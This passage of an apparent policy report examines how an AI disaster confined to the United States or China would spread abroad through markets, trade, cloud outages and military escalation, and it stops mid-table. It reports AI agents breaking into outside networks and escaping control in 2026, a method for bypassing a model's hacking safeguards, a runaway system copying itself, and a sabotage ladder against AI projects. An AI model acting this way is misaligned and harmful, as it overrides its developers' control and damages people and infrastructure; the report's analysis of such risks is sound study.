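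The fall hardly spread beyond companies connected with AI. The S&P 500 lost 1.5 percent that day, and the Dow Jones index, which contained fewer technology companies, rose. Within a month the S&P 500 reached a new record, and Hong Kong's index of Chinese technology shares gained roughly a quarter. This is the best evidence that investors can sell shares in one country's AI companies and buy shares in its rival's. But DeepSeek's success was good news for anyone who wanted cheap AI, whereas a disaster would raise the question of whether AI was safe at all. Chinese systems resemble American ones closely enough that investors might sell shares in both countries' AI companies.

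### After the incidents of 2026

Markets in 2026 provide a small test of how investors respond when AI systems escape control. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face became public in July, and more incidents followed in August and September, when OpenAI also paused some of its training. AI and chip shares fell sharply in July. According to Key4biz's *AI, allarme bolla della Banca d’Inghilterra*, an Italian report on the Bank of England's autumn meeting, investors who had borrowed had to sell and some companies with large positions lost heavily, but other markets kept working normally.

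Despite the timing, the Bank's committee did not conclude that the incidents caused the fall. It linked the risk of another sell-off to doubts about profits and discussed the incidents separately, as evidence that companies were more exposed to cyberattacks and breakdowns. No official account describes the training pauses as an event that moved markets.

Later falls followed the same pattern. On 13 October AI shares fell across Asia, and South Korea's main index, which depends heavily on chipmakers, closed 5.5 percent lower, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). By late November major share indices were down about 4 to 6 percent over three months, The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reported, and investors were again worried about whether AI companies would earn enough. In the Bank of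 England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the committee described the spillovers between markets as limited so far, but thought the spread of complex AI financing made it more likely that stress in one place would reach others.

The lack of a clear market reaction to the incidents is only partly reassuring. They did little measurable damage, and OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, so investors could not quickly sell them on an exchange. Investors also had no reason to expect governments to shut down advanced AI, but a disaster confined to one country could quickly give them one.

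### Would the dollar still be a refuge?

When investors panic, they usually buy safe assets, above all US government bonds (Treasuries). They did so in 2008 even though the panic had begun in the United States. The dollar rose by about a fifth against other major currencies between the middle of that year and November. This cushioned the losses of foreigners who owned Treasuries, because the bonds gained value in their own currencies, but it made debts harder to repay for foreigners who owed dollars.

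The dollar rose partly because foreign banks were desperate for it. European banks had bought American assets with short-term dollar loans, and by one estimate they had to renew at least $1 trillion of these when lenders withdrew. The Federal Reserve responded with swap lines, which work in four steps:

1. The Federal Reserve gives dollars to a foreign central bank, for example the European Central Bank, and receives euros of equal value.
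2. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to banks in its own region and bears the risk that they don't repay.
3. The banks use the dollars to pay their debts, so they don't have to sell American assets in a hurry.
4. On an agreed date the two central banks reverse the exchange at the original rate, and the foreign one pays interest.

Foreign central banks had drawn nearly $600 billion through the Federal Reserve's dollar swap lines by December 2008, and they drew more than $400 billion in the spring of 2020. The Federal Reserve now keeps permanent lines with the euro area, Japan, Britain, Canada and Switzerland. In both crises it also opened temporary lines with other countries, such as South Korea, Brazil and Mexico. It has no line with China, which would have to rely on its own reserves of more than $3 trillion.

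The Federal Reserve's swap lines with foreign central banks could contain a credit panic after an American AI disaster, but only if the Fed could still operate. An AI system that damaged American payment networks could stop the dollars from being sent, which did not happen in 2008. The lines also depend on the United States being willing to help other countries during its own emergency. In 2025 some European officials were already discussing whether they could still rely on the lines.

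Investors do not always seek safety in American assets when a shock starts in the United States. In April 2025, President Trump announced high tariffs on nearly all countries, and between 2 and 9 April the value of the world's shares fell by $10 trillion, according to Fortune (2025). Investors also sold Treasuries, and the dollar fell. Trump then paused most of the tariffs. The shock was smaller than that of 2008 and lasted only days.

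The difference may be that in 2008 investors feared bank failures but trusted the American government to pay its debts, whereas in April 2025 the government's own decisions worried them. After an AI disaster, Treasuries would probably attract money again if a company's system had failed and the government responded competently. Investors would be more likely to sell them if the disaster made the government look helpless or forced it to borrow enormous sums for the recovery. The Bank of England's scenario and the IMF's worst one both assume a weaker dollar.

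No good substitute for US Treasuries is as large. The Treasury market is worth nearly $30 trillion, compared with about $2 trillion for German federal bonds. Gold and the Swiss franc can't absorb trillions of dollars without becoming very expensive. Without a refuge, investors would sell more assets in more countries, and the disaster would do more harm abroad.

If the disaster happened in China, by contrast, American assets would be the obvious refuge. Money leaving China would help hold down American interest rates, and American AI companies might gain customers and investors. China's controls on moving money abroad would slow the outflow and keep more of the loss at home.

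After an American disaster, some money would move to Chinese AI companies. If their shares rose by a quarter, as Hong Kong shares did in early 2025, companies worth a combined $1 trillion would gain $250 billion on paper. This would add very little to Chinese spending, perhaps $7.5 billion a year if shareholders spent 3 cents of each dollar gained. The higher share prices would matter more for the AI race, because they would let Chinese companies raise money cheaply for chips and engineers while their American competitors struggled to borrow.

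## Lost demand, suspended services and emergency trade controls

An AI disaster in one country could affect trade elsewhere through lost demand, suspended services, and emergency controls that governments impose at home or abroad. Economists know most about lost demand because ordinary recessions also cause it. The evidence on suspended services and emergency controls comes from a few short episodes.

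### What a Chinese slump would cost other countries

Economists at the Federal Reserve studied what would happen abroad if a financial crisis suddenly halted Chinese growth (Ahmed, Correa and colleagues, 2019, *Global Spillovers of a China Hard Landing*; revised in 2022 as *Global Spillovers of a Chinese Growth Slowdown*). They based the size of the slump on past financial crises around the world. In the milder scenario, China's output falls 4 percent below its expected path, as in the median crisis. In the severe one, it falls 8.5 percent below, worse than in about four out of five past crises.

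To separate slowdowns that began in China from those that came from abroad, they used quarterly data from 2002 to 2017 on Chinese growth and eight world indicators, including oil prices, American interest rates and growth in the large rich economies. They assumed that any change in Chinese growth that the indicators could not explain had started in China. They then estimated how other economies had responded to such changes, and scaled up those responses to match a slump.

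| Country group | Loss compared with China's | Output lost in the severe scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging economies that export commodities | About three quarters | About 6% |
| Other emerging economies | About half | About 4% |
| Rich countries other than the United States | Just over a third | Just over 3.25% |
| United States | About 15 percent | Just over 1.25% |

Commodity exporters lose most because China buys so much of the world's oil and metal, and prices fall sharply when it buys less. Importers of oil and metal save money, so part of this loss is a transfer between countries. The American loss is small, according to Econbrowser's *Global Spillovers of a China Hard Landing* (2020), because the United States trades less for its size than most rich countries, has few direct financial links to China, and had more room than others to cut interest rates.

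Financial panic could make the American loss much larger. In a second model, a severe Chinese slump lowered American output by about 1 percent through trade and ordinary financial links. Adding market turmoil like that of 2015 and early 2016 raised the loss to almost 3 percent, about a third of China's. In other rich countries, the loss rose to about 3.75 percent. This result assumed that those countries' central banks could not cut interest rates further, which accounted for up to a percentage point of the loss. Interest rates are higher now, so central banks would have more room to cut them.

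In the severe scenario, China would lose $1.7 trillion of its roughly $20 trillion in output. American output is about $30 trillion, so a loss of 1.25 percent would be $375 billion, or about 22 percent of China's loss. Panic would raise that share to about half. The invented example earlier in the report assumed only 2 percent. Direct sales can explain little of the American loss, because American companies sold China only a little over $100 billion of goods in 2025, about a third of a percent of American output.

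The table's figures may be too high. Together they imply that the rest of the world would lose about $3 trillion, nearly twice as much as China would. The economists acknowledge that they would have overestimated the shocks that began in China if they left out an important outside influence on its economy. China's output also did not fall in any year between 2002 and 2017, so they had to infer the effects of a slump from much smaller changes.

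An AI disaster in China could also shut factories, which a financial crisis leaves able to produce. Foreign companies would then lose Chinese supplies as well as Chinese customers.

### Newer estimates for China and the United States

*Spillovers from Large Emerging Economies* (Abdel-Latif and Popescu, 2025), an IMF working paper, compares China with other large economies, using data on 63 countries up to 2023. It separates changes in demand, which move output and prices in the same direction, from changes in supply, which move them in opposite directions. An AI disaster would probably cause both, for example if frightened people stopped shopping and power cuts closed factories.

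The table gives the loss in other countries after one year if output in the country of origin falls by 1 percent. The economists modelled a rise in output, but in their model a fall has an equal and opposite effect.

| Source of the shock | Other advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese demand | 0.24% | 0.39% |
| Chinese supply | 0.16% | 0.27% |
| American demand | 0.23% | 0.27% |
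| American supply | 0.18% | 0.35% |

On these figures, a disaster that cost either country 10 percent of its income would cost other advanced economies around 2 percent in the first year, and emerging economies around 3 or 4 percent. Many countries would have a serious recession, but their losses would be much smaller than those in the country where the disaster happened. The effects of a Chinese shock grow with time. After three years, a 1 percent fall in China's output caused by weak demand there lowers output by 0.46 percent in advanced economies and 0.8 percent in emerging ones. The economists also estimated that China's effects on other countries had roughly doubled since the early 2000s, because China now trades much more.

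Other economists have found smaller effects. According to Abdel-Latif and Popescu, most studies estimate that a 1 percent fall in Chinese output lowers world output by 0.2 to 0.5 percent. China produces about a fifth of world output, adjusted for price differences, so a 1 percent fall there lowers the world total by about 0.2 percent even if no other country loses anything. If the studies count China in that total, the bottom of the range implies almost no spillover.

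The two groups of economists also disagree about how much the United States would lose. When Abdel-Latif and Popescu did not separate demand from supply, they estimated that a 1 percent fall in Chinese output lowered American output by 0.65 percent, about the average for rich countries. The Federal Reserve economists' first method implies a fall of about 0.15 percent. The IMF figure may be too high because its method does not isolate what caused the change, but the Federal Reserve figure leaves out most of the effect of a panic.

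Fitch Ratings also modelled a severe shock to Chinese growth. In that scenario, growth in South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam was 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points slower (BusinessToday, 2024). These are close trading partners of China, so most other countries would lose less.

### Orders for AI hardware

An AI disaster would probably reduce demand for AI equipment more than demand for other goods. If a government stopped companies from training advanced models, those companies would have little reason to buy more servers. The United States and China account for more than three quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment, according to The Korea Times. Suppliers could not easily find other customers of that size.

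Trade in AI goods grew by 29 percent between 2023 and 2025, while all trade grew by 8.3 percent. *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* reports the IMF's chief economist as saying that total trade would have grown by only 4.6 percent without AI goods. South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand are among the countries that have gained most from supplying the hardware, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026).

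These imports also protect the country where the disaster happens, because national output counts only what a country produces itself. Cancelling an imported server therefore lowers output abroad. If American companies cancelled $100 billion of data centres, including $60 billion of imported equipment, American output would at first fall by $40 billion and foreign output by $60 billion. The pass-through would be 150 percent, so other countries would lose more from this part of the disaster than the United States. The 60 percent import share is invented, but the IMF also expects imports to offset part of the boost that AI investment gives the American economy.

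China would lose less from an American halt than South Korea or Taiwan would, because it supplies little of the most advanced hardware. It exported about $420 billion of goods to the United States in 2025, equal to about 2 percent of its output. If Americans cut their purchases from China by a quarter, China would lose about half a percent of output before any further effects.

### Two months without Shanghai

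The Shanghai lockdown of 2022 is an example of a sudden shutdown inside one country. To stop an outbreak of Covid-19, the authorities confined most of the city's 25 million people to their homes from late March or early April until 1 June. Shanghai produces a little under 4 percent of China's output. Compared with a year earlier, its factories made about 60 percent less in April, and the city's total output was almost 14 percent lower in the second quarter. China's economic growth slowed from 4.8 percent in the first quarter to 0.4 percent in the second, partly because other cities had lockdowns too.

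Japanese companies felt the effects within weeks. Japan's exports to China were about 6 percent lower in April than a year earlier, although its total exports rose. Toyota stopped production lines in Japan in May because parts from Shanghai had not arrived. Japanese factory output fell about 7 percent that month. By this measure, Japan's loss was roughly as large as China's, where industrial output had fallen by a similar amount in April, whereas the American loss after the Tōhoku earthquake was not comparable to Japan's. But Japan's loss lasted only about a month. Factory output rose about 9 percent in June, and the Japanese economy as a whole still grew that quarter.

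Companies that sold to Chinese consumers also lost business. Sales at Starbucks cafés in China that had been open for at least a year fell 44 percent in the three months to early July. Apple expected shortages to cost it $4 billion to $8 billion in sales that quarter, but the lost sales came to slightly less than $4 billion, or about 5 percent of its revenue. Tesla, which has a large factory in Shanghai, delivered 18 percent fewer cars worldwide than in the previous quarter.

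It is hard to say how much of this the lockdown caused, because Russia had just invaded Ukraine, American interest rates were rising, and carmakers were still short of chips. The lockdown is also a better guide to a well-managed shutdown than to a chaotic one, because the Shanghai authorities knew what they were trying to contain. They kept the port open by housing workers on site, and in April they listed 666 companies that could restart first. A government that did not know which computers a runaway AI system controlled could not safely make such a list.

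### When foreign customers lose a service

To contain a runaway AI system, a government might have to switch off the data centres that run it. If this happened in the United States, many foreign companies could lose access to their customer records, the systems that check their employees' passwords, and the AI models their products rely on. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply over 60 percent of the world's cloud services and around 70 percent of Europe's. Chinese cloud companies have far fewer customers abroad, so a shutdown would affect other countries mainly if the disaster happened in the United States.

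If a disaster shut down data centres in the United States, a service run from Frankfurt could fail because it depended on them, even if the server in Frankfurt kept running. On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted services for about 15 hours. In Britain, Lloyds Bank customers could not reach their accounts, and the tax authority's website had problems. These customers lost service because a supplier had stopped working, not because a software fault had spread to their own computers.

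CrowdStrike, an American company, sells security software that runs deep inside its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day, and hospitals postponed treatment.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction. Technicians had to restart them one by one and delete the faulty file, often by hand. Six days later, 97 percent were working again. Most airlines recovered within a few days, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at $500 million. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. There is no equally careful estimate for the rest of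 the world.

This loss is about 0.02 percent of American output. If an outage affected ten times as many computers and lasted ten times as long, scaling the loss in proportion would give $540 billion, or almost 2 percent. Actual losses might grow faster, because companies would run out of cash and manual workarounds would fail, or more slowly, because customers would have time to move to other suppliers.

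China largely escaped the outage because few Chinese companies used CrowdStrike. A third country that depends on American software could therefore lose far more than America's rival. The outage is an imperfect example of spillover, though, because the faulty update itself crossed borders, which makes it closer to direct spread than the Amazon failure was.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

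Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking. The company replied that the method had found only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. The restrictions were the first known US use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Before the end of the month, the Commerce Department had authorised release to certain trusted partners, according to a legal bulletin that Woodward and Rogoyski cite in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026).

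The suspension probably did little economic harm. Anthropic had released the models only three days earlier (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*), so few companies could have come to depend on them, and its older models remained available. The main exception was software that switched automatically to the newest model, which The National Law Review warned could stop working.

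But the order showed how quickly foreigners can lose access. Woodward and Rogoyski, who work at a British university, point out that businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open models as a reserve.

The reserve would be weaker for some tasks. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined the hacking skills of Kimi K3, the Chinese open model. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times. Defenders use the same skills to find weaknesses in their own networks, so foreign security teams would notice the difference. Many ordinary office tasks would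 suffer less. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that open models are more exposed to political pressure than people assume.

### Closing the links from both sides

A government in an emergency often tightens its borders before it understands the threat. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States closed its airspace for about two days and searched vehicles from Canada much more closely. Trucks waited up to 12 hours at crossings that normally took minutes, and Ford stopped several American assembly lines at times because it ran short of parts. The measures also hurt suppliers in Canada, which had not been attacked.

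Foreign governments may ban products from the stricken country. The IMF treated the American tariffs of 2025 as a supply shock for the country that imposed them and a demand shock for the countries they targeted, with uncertainty reducing demand everywhere. A ban also takes a supplier from the country that imposes it and sales from the country of origin, but it is more severe than a tariff because customers cannot get the product even if they pay more. The largest American software companies earn around half their revenue abroad, so foreign bans could cost them as much as a collapse in sales at home.

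A trade ban can do far more damage than the accident that prompted it. In December 2003 American inspectors found a single cow with mad cow disease in Washington State. Japan, South Korea and dozens of other countries banned American beef, and exports fell by about four fifths in 2004. Beef exports did not return to their 2003 volume until 2011. Australian farmers took over many of the lost sales in Japan and South Korea.

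Governments could have good reasons to ban the affected country's products after an AI disaster. A runaway system with access to a company's computers might have hidden malicious code in the company's software updates, which foreign customers would install automatically. Until somebody had checked the updates, a foreign government could not be sure that the disaster was confined to one country. The case for banning hardware is weaker, because a chip that left the factory before the accident cannot carry a problem that arose later unless its maker can change its built-in software remotely.

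A simple calculation shows when a temporary ban is worth its cost. Let *f* be the probability that the product carries the fault, *D* the damage it would then do and *r* the fraction of the damage that the ban prevents. Let *m* be the weekly cost of the ban and *n* the number of weeks that inspectors need to find out whether the product is safe. The ban is worth imposing while they work if

*f* × *r* × *D* > *m* × *n*.

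Suppose that *f* is 1 percent, *r* is 80 percent and *D* is $30 billion, as in the least costly of Apollo's bounded scenarios. The expected benefit is $240 million. If the ban costs $40 million a week, it is worth imposing only if the inspection takes less than six weeks. If early checks reduce the probability of a fault to 0.1 percent, the expected benefit falls to $24 million, less than the cost of one more week. These numbers are invented, and early in a real disaster nobody would know *f* to within a factor of ten.

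Under world trade rules, a government that lacks enough scientific evidence may restrict food imports provisionally, but it must seek better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. There is no equally specific rule for AI, so governments would probably rely on broad national security exceptions, which don't require a review.

The grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner suggests how poor relations between governments could prolong an emergency restriction. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China grounded the type on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash and two days before the United States did. This was sensible, because 737 MAX aircraft everywhere had the same faulty software. The American regulator let the aircraft fly again in November 2020 and the European one in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger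 flights until January 2023. China's regulator had its own safety questions and the pandemic had reduced air travel, but relations between the Chinese and American governments were also poor, so it is hard to tell from outside how much of the delay was caution.

A Chinese ban on American AI products, or an American ban on Chinese ones, would raise the same doubt, since companies in the country imposing the ban would gain customers. Governments could limit the disruption by banning only the failed model, products built on it and updates that its developer issued after losing control, but they would need to know when control was lost. OpenAI took weeks or months to find some of its agents' break-ins in 2026. Until a developer could give a reliable date, foreign governments would have reason to ban much more.

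## How a disaster in one great power could lead to military conflict

A war could do more harm abroad than anything that travels through chips, markets or trade. A disaster that stayed inside the United States or China could lead to fighting between them in four ways:

- A government takes the runaway system's actions for a deliberate attack by its rival.
- One of the two governments stops trusting its own warning systems, or fears that the other has lost control of its nuclear weapons.
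- The rival exploits the other's temporary weakness, or the stricken government threatens or strikes first because it expects this.
- Other states sabotage or bomb the runaway system to stop it.

No AI accident has led to war, so the evidence comes from false alarms, political collapses, earlier acts of sabotage and war games.

### Mistaking a runaway system for an attack

The country where a confined disaster starts is the most likely to mistake it for a foreign attack, because most of the damage happens there. If power stations and banks failed across the United States, officials would not know at first whether an American AI system, a Chinese one or the Chinese army was responsible. Many American companies run Chinese open models, which would make the cause harder to identify. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent already speaks of "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks,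 according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

*Infinite Potential* (RAND, 2025) describes an exercise in which players took the roles of senior officials advising the American president. Cyberattacks had crippled infrastructure and killed people, and the players had to plan a response before they knew whether a foreign state, terrorists or AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. They considered retaliating if a state was to blame, but wanted to work with other governments, including China's, if the cause was a runaway AI. An exercise like this can show which options experts consider, but not how often a real government would misidentify the cause.

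Foreign governments could also mistake a mostly confined disaster for an attack, because a few of the system's actions might reach their countries, as OpenAI's agents reached Australia in 2026. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents entering sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and doubts that either government could convince the other that no attack was under way.

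However, governments have rarely answered cyberattacks with force. After NotPetya, which cost companies worldwide billions of dollars, the White House took almost eight months to blame Russia publicly, and it responded with sanctions. In 2023 American officials said Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of power, water and transport companies, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a future war. The United States warned companies, removed some of the malware and protested. In both cases the United States was at peace with the country it accused. The same intrusion during a standoff over Taiwan, or one that reached military networks, would look much more like the start of a war.

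A false report nearly led to an armed confrontation in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. An analyst at the American special operations command for the Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* (2026), the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report. The military prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air when officials discovered the error.

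CNN first reported that flawed AI-linked intelligence almost led the US military to board a Chinese ship (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The report relies on four anonymous sources (The Straits Times, 2026, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*), and neither the command involved nor the Pentagon has issued a statement. Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction. That is possible, but it would take several more steps than he describes.

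The United States has made a similar mistake before. In 1993 it accused the Chinese cargo ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent about three weeks at sea while the governments argued. Inspectors in Saudi Arabia then found none of the chemicals, but the United States refused to apologise. China was furious but did not respond militarily. However, China had consented to that inspection, whereas in 2026 armed Americans would have boarded a Chinese ship in a war zone.

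The chatbot error was not a loss of control, because nobody had trouble stopping the chatbot, but it shows how far false information can spread inside a military before someone checks it. After a real AI disaster there would be far more false information, and the people who normally check it would be busy or cut off from their computers.

In civilian emergencies, too, people speculate about causes before the facts are known. In November 2026, separate breakdowns hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the American air traffic authority. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated on television a contact's view that superintelligence might be responsible, according to International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). But he also said he was 98 percent certain that the breakdowns were not cyberattacks, so in this case the speculation did not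 cast China as an enemy. Investigators found a problem with a router installation at the air traffic authority, a software bug at JPMorgan and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft.

### Doubts about nuclear warning and custody

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm. Relations with Washington were especially bad at the time because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

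Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. Still, the case shows how little time leaders have to respond to a warning. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. The Pentagon believes that China is also preparing to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads arrive.

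An AI disaster could make such a decision harder even if the AI never touched a nuclear system. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin argue that existing AI can raise the risk of nuclear war by speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. They are writing about ordinary AI in a crisis, but a country fighting a runaway AI would have more reports to sort through and less reason to trust any of them.

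Doubt can also prevent a war, as it did in 1983, when Petrov distrusted a satellite warning and correctly judged it a false alarm. American officers who suspected that an AI had corrupted their screens might be slower to believe warnings of an attack. But they might also fear losing contact with their own forces, and so raise the alert level or let lower-ranking commanders act on their own. China could take this as preparation for a strike.

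The Soviet collapse is the best test of how a nuclear power responds when its rival falls apart. In August 1991, plotters in Moscow isolated President Mikhail Gorbachev in Crimea for three days and took away the equipment he needed to authorise a nuclear launch. By the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved, leaving its roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons spread across several new countries. More than 3,000 warheads for long-range missiles and bombers were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

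The American government did not take advantage of the Soviet collapse militarily. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and took American bombers off alert, and Gorbachev soon announced similar steps. In December, Congress passed a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The money paid for secure rail cars, storage and the dismantling of missiles and submarines. By the end of 1996 all the warheads in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had gone to Russia.

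This supports the idea that *w*, the value a government puts on gaining on its rival, can turn negative when the rival's nuclear weapons are at risk. The United States feared those weapons enough to pay to keep its main enemy's army competent. But the $400 million was only a little over 0.1 percent of the American defence budget, and the Soviet collapse also brought the United States a huge relative gain. American defence spending fell from about 5 percent of output in 1990 to 3 percent in 2000.

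Russian and American officials had several years to do this work, and by then they were on good terms. In an AI disaster, officials might have only days. It is hard to imagine China letting American technicians near its warheads during an emergency, or the United States letting Chinese technicians near its own.

### When weakness tempts a rival

Countries have sometimes attacked neighbours that looked weak. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, after Iran's new revolutionary government had purged the army, and Somalia invaded Ethiopia in 1977, three years after a revolution there. Neither invader won. Iran fought back for eight years, and Ethiopia drove the Somalis out with Soviet and Cuban help.

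An AI disaster in the United States could tempt China to move against Taiwan, which it claims as its territory. Xi repeated his warnings about the island at the Beijing summit in May 2026, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026). An invasion across more than 100 kilometres of sea would take months to prepare, and much of that work would be visible to satellites. A disaster that lasted a few weeks would probably be over before China was ready to invade. A blockade would need less preparation, and the Chinese navy has practised parts of one around the island.

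Rivals have passed up several chances to exploit a great power's weakness. In the spring of 2020, a Covid outbreak infected more than 1,000 of the crew of the American aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and kept it in port at Guam for about two months. China sent a carrier past Japan in April and criticised American conduct, but did nothing larger. American missile submarines remained hidden at sea throughout, as they would during most imaginable AI disasters. A rival that believes those submarines can still fire is much less tempted to exploit weakness on land.

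### When a government in trouble strikes first

A government hit by an AI disaster might start a conflict to distract its citizens. Political scientists call this diversionary war, and their usual example is Argentina, whose military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, during a recession and days after large protests. They were defeated in about ten weeks and soon lost power.

Researchers who have looked for a general pattern disagree:

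| Study | What the researchers compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrom and Job, 1986 | American uses of force and conditions at home and abroad | Domestic politics mattered more than the situation abroad |
| Meernik and Waterman, 1996 | American crises and domestic conditions | Little or no link |
| Johnston, 1998 | China's military disputes and unrest at home | Little or no link |
| Chiozza and Goemans, 2003 | Leaders' risk of losing office and the crises they started | Leaders at higher risk started fewer crises |
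| Fravel, 2005 | China's territorial disputes and threats to the regime | China compromised more when the regime felt insecure |
| Oneal and Tir, 2006 | Economic growth and fatal disputes | Slow growth made democracies somewhat more likely to start one, but the effect was small |

M. Taylor Fravel's study is the most relevant to a disaster in China. He found that China had offered substantial concessions in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, often when it needed its neighbours' help against unrest in border regions. A Chinese government fighting a runaway AI might likewise want peace on its borders. But Fravel found that China conceded much less over Taiwan and other territory it considers part of the homeland.

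Most of these studies measure ordinary trouble, such as slow growth, protests or poor approval ratings. The September 11 attacks were more like a sudden disaster. President George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51 to 90 percent in the days after the attacks, so he did not need a war to distract the public. Within two years, his government had invaded Afghanistan, which had sheltered the attackers, and then Iraq, which had not taken part.

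A frightened public may support a war against a country that did not cause the harm. But China has hundreds of nuclear warheads, whereas Afghanistan and Iraq could not strike American cities when the United States invaded them. An American government already dealing with a disaster at home would have strong reasons to avoid fighting China. It seems more likely to threaten China than to attack it, for example by publicly warning that it would treat any Chinese movement near Taiwan as an act of war. Such a warning could keep the peace, but it could also provoke a clash.

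### Sabotage and strikes from outside

Other governments might attack a runaway AI system if its owners could not stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a system of deterrence based on the threat of such attacks. In this system, if one state tried to build AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state expects this, none would try. The name is a play on mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed.

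The sabotage would become more severe in stages:

1. Spies find out how far the project has got.
2. Hackers secretly spoil training, for example by corrupting data or damaging chips.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the power supply or the cooling of the data centres.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on this escalation ladder in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people and be less likely to be mistaken for the start of a general war.

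Deterrence is meant to prevent a disaster, so once one happens, deterrence has already failed or never applied. A rival would then aim to contain the AI system, and would have little reason to attack unless it expected the system to spread abroad. Convincing evidence that the disaster was confined would remove that motive. But the country of origin would struggle to provide such evidence while still searching its own networks, and a rival that waited for it might lose its only chance to contain the system.

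The rival could also offer help. If the affected country's government accepted, foreign engineers could block the system's traffic at the border or share a method for finding its copies. If the government refused, the same engineers could break into the country's networks. The affected country might then be unable to tell the foreign sabotage from the runaway system's actions, and could decide that the rival had caused the disaster.

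States have usually not gone to war over covert sabotage. Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have written, destroyed about 1,000 uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2009 and 2010 and spread to roughly 100,000 computers around the world. Iran did not go to war over it, but American officials later blamed Iranian hackers for attacks on American banks, which may have been retaliation.

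Bombing a nuclear power's facilities would risk nuclear retaliation. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq and Syria, but neither country had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials discussed an attack in 1969, but neither government went ahead. China is far better able to retaliate today than it was in the 1960s, so another government seems unlikely to bomb Chinese facilities unless it believes that its own survival is at stake.

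The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised the scheme in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They doubted that states could tell how close a rival was to a breakthrough or reliably stop it by attacking, and they worried that an attack would escalate. Detection is less of a problem when a runaway system is doing damage everyone can see, but an attack is less likely to stop a system that has copied itself to other sites.

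Experience from *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI, is consistent with the RAND criticism. Its organisers reviewed 43 games they had run over four years. Cybersecurity was often critical, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. Players often reached international agreements but then had trouble keeping them. The review relies on the organisers' observations, so it does not measure how often sabotage leads to war.

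### The price of a war over Taiwan

Economists have mostly estimated the cost of a US–China conflict through the example of Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2016 | Severe conventional war lasting a year | Chinese output 25–35% lower, American output 5–10% lower |
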